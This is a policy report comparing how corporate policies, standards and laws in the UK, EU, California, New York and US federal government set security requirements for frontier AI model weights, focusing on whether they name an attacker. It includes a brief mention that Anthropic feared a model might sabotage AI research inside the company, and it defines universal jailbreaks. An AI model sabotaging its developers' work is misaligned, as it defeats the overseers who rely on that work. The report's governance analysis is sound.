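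A developer that sets its own requirements can also relax them, as Anthropic did with its testing schedule in 2024. That year it finished a round of capability tests three days after its own three-month deadline. In October it revised its rules to extend the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had encouraged rushed, lower-quality testing. The explanation is plausible and the delay was trivial, but a company that missed a regulator's deadline couldn't have doubled it. The same revision removed protection against two kinds of attack from the lower ASL-2 standard, including distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on the model's answers. Anthropic said models under ASL-2 weren't yet dangerous enough to need the protection.

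In May 2025, Anthropic changed which insiders its ASL-3 standard had to stop. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" ones. The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because a new employee with no hacking skill would qualify if she could request temporary access to the systems that hold the model weights. Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote, but it meant the standard no longer required protection against the people best placed to steal a model.

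Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers behind the standard. For weapons, it feared large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets around a model's refusals, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also thought too few employees could steal the weights to change the risk much. For AI research, it feared that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

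The reason about sabotage is sound as far as it goes. The one about weapons is weaker, because an employee who posted the weights online would give large numbers of people the unguarded model that Anthropic feared. The company can fix a jailbreak, but it couldn't take back weights that had been posted. The claim about numbers also depends on how many people can request access, which the policy doesn't state. If Nevo's calculation is redone with the company 99.9 percent sure of each person, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is about 5 percent with 50 people and about 63 percent with 1,000.

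Version 3.0 weakened the commitment itself. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would restrict deployment and further training if it couldn't show that it met the ASL-3 standard. A model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have required at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic now recommends that protection to the industry but says it can't follow the recommendation "unilaterally and unconditionally".

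Anthropic replies to critics that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore makes some of its promises conditional. If it has a significant lead with a model that automates AI research, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary. Neither promise applies when a close rival has poor security. Anthropic gives that situation as its reason for the rewrite, but a company would also be most tempted then to save money on its own defences.

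*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, concludes that the policy is a plan of action and not a set of commitments, so everything depends on trusting the company. That seems a little too strong, since Anthropic does commit to publishing reports and keeping its ASL-3 protections, but it fairly describes the higher thresholds. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* later covered an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who had included version 3 in a list of complaints about the company. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These are good reasons to think better of Anthropic's intentions, but they don't make its policy any more binding.

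Companies have also raised their targets. In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised its standard for misuse risks to Security Level 2+. In November Anthropic postponed training its next model from that month to January, after raising the safety and security standards it had to meet first. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Anthropic wanted time to better protect its weights, among other things. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

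A six-week wait is a real sacrifice when, by Amodei's account, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. It is also the best evidence that a developer may do more than its written policy requires. But in its policy revisions from 2024 to early 2026, Anthropic narrowed the set of attackers it promised to stop and then made its strongest security target a recommendation. A company can improve its actual defences even as it promises less. Under the legislation Amodei proposes, developers would have to assess their security before training a frontier model, and a regulator could block the training, so the company would no longer be the only one deciding whether to wait.

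## Baselines that name no attacker

Unlike frontier developers, most organisations that build or adapt AI models make things like customer-service chatbots and fraud detectors, which few thieves would spend $10 million to steal. A baseline is a set of minimum security measures for all organisations that build or adapt AI models, and it usually does not name an attacker. The UK government published one for AI in January 2025, and a European standards body has since turned it into a formal standard.

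### Why leave the attacker out

A rule for thousands of firms can't sensibly name one attacker. If it named OC4, a ten-person company selling a chatbot that summarises documents would have to prepare for an intelligence service. A frontier developer could comply with a rule that named OC2 while doing far too little. A baseline avoids the choice by requiring measures that help against almost anyone, such as knowing which machines hold a copy of the model and limiting who can open it.

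A baseline is also easier to audit, as lists of controls generally are. Two auditors would probably agree on whether a company has published a way for outsiders to report security flaws, or whether it keeps a list of its models and datasets.

Good security practices also go out of date more slowly than descriptions of attackers. Attackers are far more capable than they were twenty years ago, but it's still wise to give each employee only the access she needs. A baseline can still become less effective over time, and this is harder to notice because its advice remains correct even as it protects the company less.

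The last of the four arguments, about secrecy, is probably the weakest. Every state intelligence service can learn from a public rule naming OC3 that compliant companies may not have prepared for it. Anthropic's earlier policy revealed similar information by listing the state programmes it excluded. But a capable service can find out a good deal anyway by probing a company's network, and a government can keep the sensitive details secret, as the NRC does for reactors.

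### From a British code to a European standard

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025, after a public consultation the previous summer. It wrote the code with the National Cyber Security Centre and then took it to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. The government's *Response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) explains that ETSI gives industry a key role, publishes its standards free of charge and usually works fast.

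In April 2025, less than three months later, ETSI published the technical specification TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A guide with worked examples followed in May. On 8 December ETSI adopted the text, with small changes, as a full European standard, EN 304 223.

The British code and the European standard are nearly identical. Both have 13 principles and 72 provisions, covering a model's life from design to disposal. The technical specification has the same number of each, according to ETSI (2025). In the European standard, 49 of the provisions are requirements, marked by the word "shall", and the other 23 are recommendations. One of its definitions still mentions "the voluntary Code", apparently left over from the British text.

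Most of the provisions address developers, who create or adapt a model, system operators, who run one in their own infrastructure, and data custodians, who control the data it uses. The UK government confirmed that frontier AI is within the code's scope. A frontier developer that serves its own model to customers is both a developer and a system operator.

All of these documents are voluntary, so "shall" matters only to an organisation that chooses to follow them. The European standard does require national standards bodies to publish or endorse it and withdraw anything that conflicts with it, with a deadline of 30 September 2026. Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), lists its version as valid from 31 December 2025, and iTeh Standards (2026) gives 6 January 2026 as the publication date in Slovenia. These dates show that standards bodies are adopting the standard, but they aren't evidence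 that any developer follows it.

### The company chooses its own threats

The provision on threat modelling requires developers and system operators to "analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems". It recommends regular reviews and gives three examples of attacks to consider: training data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. The last two extract information about the training data, and none of the three is the theft of model weights.

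The provision also doesn't set a minimum level of attacker that a company must defend against. A company has to document its security risks, so an auditor could see which threats it had considered. But if the company had considered only amateurs, the auditor would struggle to identify any requirement in the standard that it had broken.

Only one provision mentions model weights by name. It requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential. The UK government added this provision after the consultation. It doesn't specify what the protections should be proportionate to, which could be the company's own losses from a theft or the losses to everyone.

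Another provision suggests the narrower reading. It tells system operators to choose controls by weighing several factors, including cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". The company in the earlier example, which turned down a $50 million upgrade because it counted only its own losses, could probably claim to have followed the standard.

The standard does require AI systems to "withstand" adversarial attacks, which it defines as specially crafted inputs that make a model produce errors or unintended results. This sounds more like a requirement that names an attacker, but it doesn't cover theft, since a thief can copy the model file without tricking the model.

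### A frontier developer's weights under the standard

Neither ETSI nor RAND seems to have published a comparison of their two schemes. The comparison below is this report's own, based on the wording of the standard and RAND's categories, and a security specialist might judge some items differently.

To follow the European standard, a developer that has paying customers and lets 60 employees read the weights must keep an inventory of its models and what they connect to. It must review who can reach them, create separate environments for development, and limit each person's access there to what the work requires. It must also log what users and systems do, test a plan for handling incidents, and publish a way to report flaws. The standard recommends independent security testers but does not require them.

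Several of these measures resemble RAND's SL2. But the standard doesn't mention encrypting the weights, hardware login keys, or keeping weights off laptops. It doesn't even specify multifactor authentication, which is part of SL1. A company that took "proportionate" to require little would end up somewhere between SL1 and SL2.

The accompanying guide from ETSI is more demanding. Its examples for a company that offers a large language model include storing the weights in a dedicated, isolated enclave, encrypting model files, and setting up alerts for unusual access. It also suggests using two public catalogues of attack methods, MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, to identify threats. A developer that did all this might reach roughly SL2, with a few features of SL3. However, a developer can conform to the standard without following the guide.

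Neither version comes close to stopping OC4. The table takes the eight methods that RAND considers feasible for states but not for lesser attackers, and groups the three physical ones together:

| OC4 method | Closest provision in the European standard | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in products that control access | Risk assessment of external components | How to find a flaw that a state planted in a reputable product |
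| Reconstructing the model through its public interface | Controls on the interface, such as rate limits | How much effort by the attacker the limits must withstand |
| Side-channel attacks | None specific | Shielding, noise and other protection against leaked signals |
| Evading physical access controls, breaking into secure hardware, armed break-in | None specific | Guards, locks and tamper-resistant equipment |
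| Placing a candidate in a job | Limits on each person's access | Vetting, and what happens when the job requires access |
| Leverage over the organisation | None specific | Vetting of investors and others with influence |

The standard therefore has no specific provision against five of the eight methods, and only a partial one against the other three. An OC4 attacker can also use simpler methods, such as bribing one of the 60 employees. Limits on access wouldn't help much, because that employee needs the weights for his work, and the standard has no cap on outgoing data to slow him down. The logs might show what he had done, but by then the attacker would have the weights.

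A company could decide that proportionate protection for a model that helps people make biological weapons means SL4, implement it fully, and comply with the standard. A rival with an equally dangerous model could do the minimum and also comply. If an auditor certified both, their customers and the public couldn't tell from the certificates which company could stop an attack by a state.

### What the UK consultation found

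The government received 123 responses, 68 percent of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80 percent supported its plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11 percent opposed it. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 percent. But the government didn't ask whether the code should name an attacker, so the responses are evidence of support for a baseline, but not for leaving the attacker out. The government's summary doesn't name the respondents, so readers can't tell from it what frontier developers thought.

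Only 45 percent of those who answered thought the draft gave enough detail, while 32 percent thought it didn't. The UK government wrongly called the 45 percent a majority. It put the extra detail in a separate guide because it "did not want to make it prescriptive".

For the same reason, it removed fixed time periods from the provisions on staff training. It also shortened the provisions on security testing after some respondents found them too detailed and pointed out that no agreed international framework existed. These changes make the code easier for a small company to follow. But they weaken the argument that an auditor can check a baseline item by item, because "train staff every year" is much easier to check than "review training regularly".

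A minority wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory at once. The government replied that most respondents supported its approach. Other respondents agreed with the government that regulation would burden smaller companies in particular. Sixty-two percent of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs and other effects expected some, but very few supplied figures. The government said it believed a successful attack would cost more than good security, but it also gave no figures.

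Some respondents raised risks from frontier AI, and fewer mentioned employees and supply chains. The final code requires security training and encourages staff to report risks, but it doesn't call for vetting anyone. That would be a serious omission if the code were meant to be the only rule for frontier developers, but in the foreword the minister promised separate binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems".

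### NIST's unfinished overlays

In the United States, NIST has been developing more detailed AI overlays for the same catalogue of controls that the SL5 draft uses. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, they will cover generative AI, predictive AI, single and multiple AI agents, and AI developers. The project therefore sorts its controls by how an organisation uses AI rather than by who might attack it.

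Progress has been slow. NIST planned to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it instead released an annotated outline for organisations that use predictive AI (NIST, 2026) and invited comments before writing the draft. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), still listed no published overlay in May 2026.

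The developer overlay matters most for protecting weights, but it seems to be among the least certain. NIST (2025) describes it as a mapping from the catalogue to existing guidance on secure software development and a draft on the misuse of powerful models, and marks it "resources pending".

NIST has also released a draft Cyber AI Profile for public comment. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* explains that the overlays are meant to complement the profile and let organisations adapt their controls to their own needs. NIST says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply.

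This freedom is part of a move away from fixed security levels. RAND described that move in 2024 and accepted it for organisations whose failures mostly hurt themselves. A shop that protects its own sales records, for example, knows what they're worth and loses money if it misjudges how much protection they need. The case for flexible baselines is therefore good for most of the organisations they cover but poor for the few that hold the most dangerous models.

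NIST could deal with those few without abandoning its approach, because an overlay can start from a named attacker, as the SL5 draft does. NIST could publish its developer overlay in two versions, one for ordinary companies and one for those that need to stop OC4. It would still need the resources to write both, and someone would have to decide which developers must use the second.

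## Statutes and the European code

Unlike a voluntary baseline, a statute binds AI developers. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that cover the security of frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state and international frameworks and found that nearly all require security measures such as protecting model weights from unauthorised access. They differ in how much they specify about the attacker. Bills in California and New York mentioned capable attackers, but the laws that replaced them don't. In Europe, drafters first proposed one of RAND's security levels as the minimum for a code of practice, then told each company to name its own attackers.

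### The attacker in California's vetoed bill

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047*. The bill would have required developers to put in place reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification before they began training a covered model. The protections would have had to suit the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

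"Advanced persistent threat" is a security term for a skilled group that gets into a network and stays there. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* defined it as an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources" that can use several kinds of attack, including hacking, physical intrusion and deception. The definition closely follows one that NIST had used for years. An early print of the bill already defined the term.

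RAND's categories show how vague the definition is. OC4 and OC5 operations clearly fit. An OC3 crime syndicate with $1 million might also fit, since it has expertise and can combine hacking with bribery. "Significant resources" could therefore mean $1 million or $1 billion. "Other sophisticated actors" widens the range further.

SB 1047 required reasonable protections appropriate to the risk, and it treated these attackers as one source of risk. It didn't require developers to defeat them. If a foreign intelligence service had stolen a model, the developer could have argued that it had considered such services and that stopping them would have cost too much to be reasonable. The bill was therefore only partly a named-attacker requirement. But a developer could not have planned only for amateurs and claimed that it had no duty to consider other attackers.

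*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this wording went too far and called it the bill's "single biggest flaw". The post expected the flaws it listed to cost AI companies money, reduce their productivity and help their Chinese competitors. However, it quotes a version of the clause without the word "reasonable", which the final bill includes. A duty to take reasonable precautions against advanced persistent threats is much milder than a flat duty to keep them out, which would have been close to impossible to meet.

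The bill was more detailed about how compliance would be checked. It required each developer to have a written protocol, with requirements stated objectively enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. From 2026, an independent auditor would have examined compliance every year under regulations from a state agency. Those regulations might have specified which "sophisticated actors" auditors should consider, though the bill didn't require the agency to do so.

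Penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the caps would be $20 million and $60 million. The first figure equals the gap between cost and savings in the earlier example of the $50 million upgrade. But the penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that expected to get away with poor security for a few years would have given these penalties less weight.

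Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost, when a smaller model used for something sensitive could be as dangerous. He didn't single out the clause on attackers.

### California replaces protection with disclosure

Wiener's next bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), became law a year later. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have used or plan to use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's approach to securing unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

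That phrase covers every possible thief without describing any. But it does mention insiders, which SB 1047's security clause didn't, so a framework that discussed only outside hackers would be incomplete. "Unreleased" presumably includes the weights of a model that customers can use through the company's servers but can't download, because otherwise the clause would stop protecting a model on the day it went on sale.

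SB 1047 would have required developers to have reasonable security, whereas SB 53 requires them to describe their security and follow that description. One company might write that it will protect its weights against crime syndicates and corrupt employees, as defined by RAND, while another might write that it follows industry best practice and limits access to those who need it. Both descriptions would probably satisfy SB 53's security clause, even if the two companies' models were equally dangerous.

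The company that wrote more would also take on more legal risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation when a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. The first company could be in violation if it lacked a defence that it had promised against syndicates. The second could hardly break its promise at all. This is a poor incentive to give a company that is deciding whether to name an attacker. (It has some protection, since the ban on misleading statements excludes those made reasonably and in good faith.)

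A developer can also lower its target, but it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This would help outsiders spot a change like the one in May 2025, when Anthropic excluded more insiders from its target, if it counted as material. A developer may redact details to protect national security or its own cybersecurity, and could plausibly redact the attacker for either reason. It would generally have to explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

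Companies below the revenue threshold don't need a framework. A startup with revenue of $300 million could use its investors' money to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would have to publish a short transparency report when it released the model, and it would have to report serious incidents. But it wouldn't have to disclose anything about how it guards the weights, though they would be as useful to a thief as a richer company's.

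The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, helps explain the difference between the two bills. Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto, and SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations. The committee calls the bill's approach "very light-touch" and says it relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable, without prescribing particular standards for what they disclose.

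The committee also lists what Wiener gave up to satisfy opponents. He dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The phrase about attackers isn't on the list, most likely because it belonged to a duty to provide security that SB 53 never contained, so nobody had to negotiate it away. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

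One of the concessions, on reporting stolen weights, matters a good deal to anyone who later wants to choose which attacker a requirement should name. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had 72 hours to report a theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it for weapons research, the company would probably have nothing to report, because nobody had been hurt. Without that report, California would know less about which kinds of attack succeed against frontier developers.

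### New York follows

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change in less than a year. An early Senate print, S. 6953-A, required each large developer to implement a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". The later print that lawmakers passed in June 2025 appears to have kept this wording.

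"Sophisticated actors" is even vaguer than California's phrase, because the early print doesn't define it. The surrounding duty is also softer. It required a developer to describe protections that would work if successfully implemented, and to implement the protocol containing them. But the print also required yearly outside audits and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The protocol had to be detailed enough for a third party to check, so an auditor could fairly have marked down one that mentioned no attacker more capable than an unskilled amateur.

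Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating amendments that lawmakers would pass in the new year, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a new one, most of it copied from California. Its clause on weights repeats SB 53's word for word, including "internal or external parties", and no longer mentions sophisticated actors.

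Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Hochul's stated concern that the bill regulated large models "without adequate specificity", and explains that the amendments address it by aligning the act with California's. Her complaint is reasonable when applied to "sophisticated actors", which could mean almost anyone from a lone hacker to a state. A drafter could have fixed that vagueness by defining the phrase, for instance as RAND's OC3. Instead, the amended act is less specific about who might steal a model, though it is more specific in other places. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) also reports that California's text largely replaced the original, with several important provisions surviving. The convenience to developers of having one set of rules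 for both states probably mattered more than the merits of any single phrase.

New York kept some differences from California. A California framework must describe how a company "approaches" its subjects, while a New York one must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than California's 15 days, although like California it doesn't cover thefts that injure nobody. According to BillTrack50, the new maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the early print. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the New York act also exempts universities and explicitly covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

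The most interesting difference is the regulator, an office within New York's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the department has broad powers to make rules and has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. The department could perhaps decide that a framework doesn't describe security "in detail" unless it identifies the attackers the company has prepared for. This would be a modest use of its powers and would produce something close to the European arrangement described below. A rule that every large developer must defeat OC4 would be much harder to justify, because the act requires companies to disclose and follow their practices but doesn't set a level of protection.

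### "Adequate" in the AI Act

The European Union instead put a general duty in law and explained it in a voluntary code. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024) has required the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It would therefore cover the earlier example of a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, which the California and New York laws would not.

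The article doesn't define "adequate" or name an attacker. One of the act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret a European law, mentions model theft, leaks, unauthorised releases and cyberattacks. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets in a way that fits the circumstances and the risks. A company that ignored theft altogether would therefore have little defence. But the recital doesn't specify whether companies should guard against a blackmailer or an army.

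Unlike the two American laws, Article 55 requires a result. A Californian developer that publishes a weak plan and follows it has probably complied with SB 53, but it could still be in breach of Article 55 because the plan wasn't adequate. The act leaves much of the work of defining "adequate" to a code of practice.

### The code's security goal

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) for the European Commission and published three drafts for comment before the final version in July 2025. The third draft, from March, came very close to a named-attacker requirement. It called for security against well-resourced, motivated adversaries below the level of states, including insiders, and set RAND's SL3 or an equivalent as the minimum. Companies were to meet SL4 or SL5 where the risk required it. An inspector could have checked RAND's report to see which attackers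 SL3 is meant to stop.

The final version requires each signatory to define a "security goal" that names the threat actors its protections are meant to stop, rather than setting a RAND level. The goal must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for states, and any other attackers the company expects. In setting it, the company must consider its model's current and likely future capabilities.

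The minimum is still recognisably OC3, which RAND built from criminal groups and insiders, but the text no longer gives numbers. A "non-state external threat" could be a syndicate with a million dollars or a student working over a weekend, and a company that had prepared only for the student could claim to have covered the category. Under the third draft, the Commission could have easily rebutted that claim. Now it has to argue that preparing only for the student isn't a serious reading of the text, which is probably true but takes longer.

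The code gives developers similar room in how they treat insiders. A developer might follow Anthropic's old ASL-3 standard and cover only insiders who can't get access to the systems that process the weights. It would then have named insiders, as the code requires, but left out those most able to steal a model. An official who wanted the code to be meaningful would have to reject this approach.

The European code covers states only under the phrase "other expected threat actors". A developer that knows a foreign service has been probing its network can hardly claim not to expect an attack from it. After years of public warnings, even a developer without such evidence would find it awkward to leave states out. But once it names them, it must have protections that meet its security goal, so it has the same reason as a Californian company to keep its list of expected attackers as short as it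 reasonably can.

The drafters partly made up for the missing level with a list of controls. An appendix covers encryption and access limits for unreleased weights, hardened interfaces, staff screening, and testing of the defences. A company may substitute another measure if it achieves the same objective. The code therefore combines a list of controls with an attacker to defend against, much as SAFE-AI does, except that the company chooses the attacker. The security commitment does not apply to any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. This exemption is sensible because few people would try to steal a model worse than one they can get for free, but it assumes that a single scale of capability captures everything a thief might want.

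Elsewhere, according to the text that METR quotes, the code requires signatories to sort each systemic risk into measurable tiers defined by what a model can do. It has no equally exact requirement for describing attackers, so a developer may have to state precisely when a model becomes dangerous but only roughly who must be prevented from taking it.

Lobbying may explain why the drafters dropped SL3, since companies and their trade associations complained throughout the drafting that the code was too burdensome, but the two texts alone can't settle this. There were also respectable reasons for the change. RAND hadn't written its levels to be adopted as law, and a European rule that depended on an American think tank's report would have been stuck with that report's view of attackers in 2024. The drafters could have avoided the second problem by copying the description of OC3 into the code,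 but they would then have had to update it themselves.

Signing the code is voluntary, but most of the large Western developers signed in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the security goal. Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means. It doesn't have to name an attacker, but it would struggle to explain why its protection was adequate without saying what it was protecting against.

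Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, require a provider to fix a problem, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3 percent is $600 million, compared with California's $1 million. The power to ask for information may matter more in practice. The Commission can ask a signatory for its security goal and for evidence that its defences meet it, and can fine the company for a misleading answer. Much of this will happen out of public view, because the code requires companies to send their full security plans to the Commission but to publish only summaries, and only where publishing them helps to deal with the risk.

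The table compares these laws with the two American texts that didn't survive:

| Law | Who is covered | Security duty | Attackers mentioned | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or large adaptations of them | Reasonable protections before training begins | Advanced persistent threats and other sophisticated actors | 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent, if the violation caused harm, theft or an imminent threat |
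| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework that describes security for unreleased weights | "Internal or external parties" | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, early print (2025) | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Implement a protocol that describes reasonable protections | "Sophisticated actors" | $10 million, then $30 million |
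| New York RAISE Act, as amended (in force January 2027) | As in SB 53, for models with a link to New York | Publish and follow a detailed framework | "Internal or external parties" | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Adequate protection, plus a security goal for signatories | None in Article 55. In the code, non-state outsiders, insiders and others the company expects | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

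### Reading an attacker into "reasonable"

A judge deciding whether a company's security was reasonable will end up considering attackers even if the law never mentions them. Judges have long done something similar in negligence cases. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a well-known 1947 American decision about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. If the precaution cost less, a careful owner would have taken it.

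This test counts harm to other people, which companies tend to leave out of their own budgets. In the earlier example, the $50 million upgrade prevents $200 million of expected harm to outsiders, so under Hand's test a developer that refused to buy it was careless. But that figure assumes that the upgrade makes a theft ten percentage points less likely, which depends on who is trying to break in. The upgrade might stop most syndicates but hardly any states. To estimate the probability, the judge has to decide which attackers the company should have expected, so she effectively names an attacker even though the test's wording doesn't.

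The old cases also limit an industry's ability to set its own low standard, because a court can find common practice inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios that would have warned of a storm, even though few tug owners supplied them. SB 1047 likewise treated how a developer compared with its peers as relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care, "but not conclusive".

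So a court could read an attacker into "reasonable", but I wouldn't want a security team to rely on it. The court would do so only after a theft had led to a lawsuit, too late to protect the weights. It would also find the attack easier to foresee than it was, because it would know that the attack had worked. And the injured people would have to show that better security would have prevented their loss. If the thief was a very strong attacker, such as an OC5 operation, the company could argue that no reasonable precaution would have kept it out, so the company's lack of login keys made no difference. If nobody knows who the thief was, which is common enough, both sides will have to argue about an unknown attacker.

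A further difficulty in California and New York is that the new laws contain no general duty of reasonable security for a court to interpret. An injured person could still sue for ordinary negligence, but the attorney general enforcing SB 53 would examine whether the company kept its published promises. The relevant attacker in that case is the one the company named, if it named any.

The EU's Court of Justice has already interpreted a word much like "adequate". In 2023 it ruled on a case in which hackers had taken the personal data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. Data protection law requires "appropriate" security, and the court held that the break-in didn't by itself prove that the agency's security had been inappropriate. A national court had to assess the agency's measures against the risks, and the agency had to prove that those measures were good enough. If the court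 treated Article 55 the same way, a developer wouldn't be in breach just because a highly skilled attacker got through. It would still need to explain which attackers it had prepared for and why that was enough, and a security goal written years earlier would be the obvious starting point.

An auditor is in a weaker position than either court because she has to judge the defences before anyone has attacked them, and she has no power to decide what the law means. If she is told to certify that security is "reasonable", she can choose an attacker herself, accept the company's choice, or use a checklist instead. Under the European code, she doesn't have to make that decision when the company's goal is specific. For example, if the goal is to stop a syndicate of ten professionals with a million dollars, she can try to work out whether the defences would do so. But if the goal mentions only "non-state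 external threats", she still has to decide what skills and resources to assume the attackers have.

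## What the United States federal government has adopted

No federal law requires AI developers in general to stop a particular attacker. Since 2023 the White House and Congress have named attackers several times, usually nation-states, but mostly in documents that are not binding on developers. One enacted provision will bind some developers, but it covers only what the Pentagon buys and barely describes the attacker.

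Three facts matter about each measure: whether it names an attacker, whether developers have to comply, and whether it is still in force.

### Promises and reports before 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property, give access only to people whose jobs required it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. Insiders were the only attackers they named. The programme had to match the protection a company gave its most valuable trade secrets, a standard that reflects only the company's own losses. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. No such federal regulation has, so the commitments nominally still stand.

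Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed that October, required developers only to report on their security. Any company planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government how it protected the training process against "sophisticated threats". A separate item covered the protection of the model's weights and named no attacker. The order didn't define "sophisticated threats" or set a level of protection, so a company could have complied by truthfully reporting that its defences were poor. The reports might still have shown officials which attackers each company had prepared for, which a regulator would want to know before choosing an attacker that the whole industry must stop. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised a rule for quarterly reports.

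In its last week, the Biden administration also issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a chip export rule. The rule limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and, for the first time, required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models. Companies that wanted general permission to build data centres abroad had to meet security conditions drawn largely from existing federal baselines.

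The chip rule specified which countries should not get the chips or weights, above all China, but it didn't name the attacker that companies had to stop. China could try to steal a model with a routine operation or a top-priority one, and the rule didn't specify which a company had to defeat. It also dealt mainly with exports, so it would have done little to protect weights that stayed in the United States. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

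### The Action Plan and the order of June 2026

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 probably describes a stronger attacker than any other federal document on AI security. It calls for data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". RAND classes such attackers as OC5, but its standard only requires that defences could "plausibly" stop "most" of their attacks, and the plan includes neither qualification.

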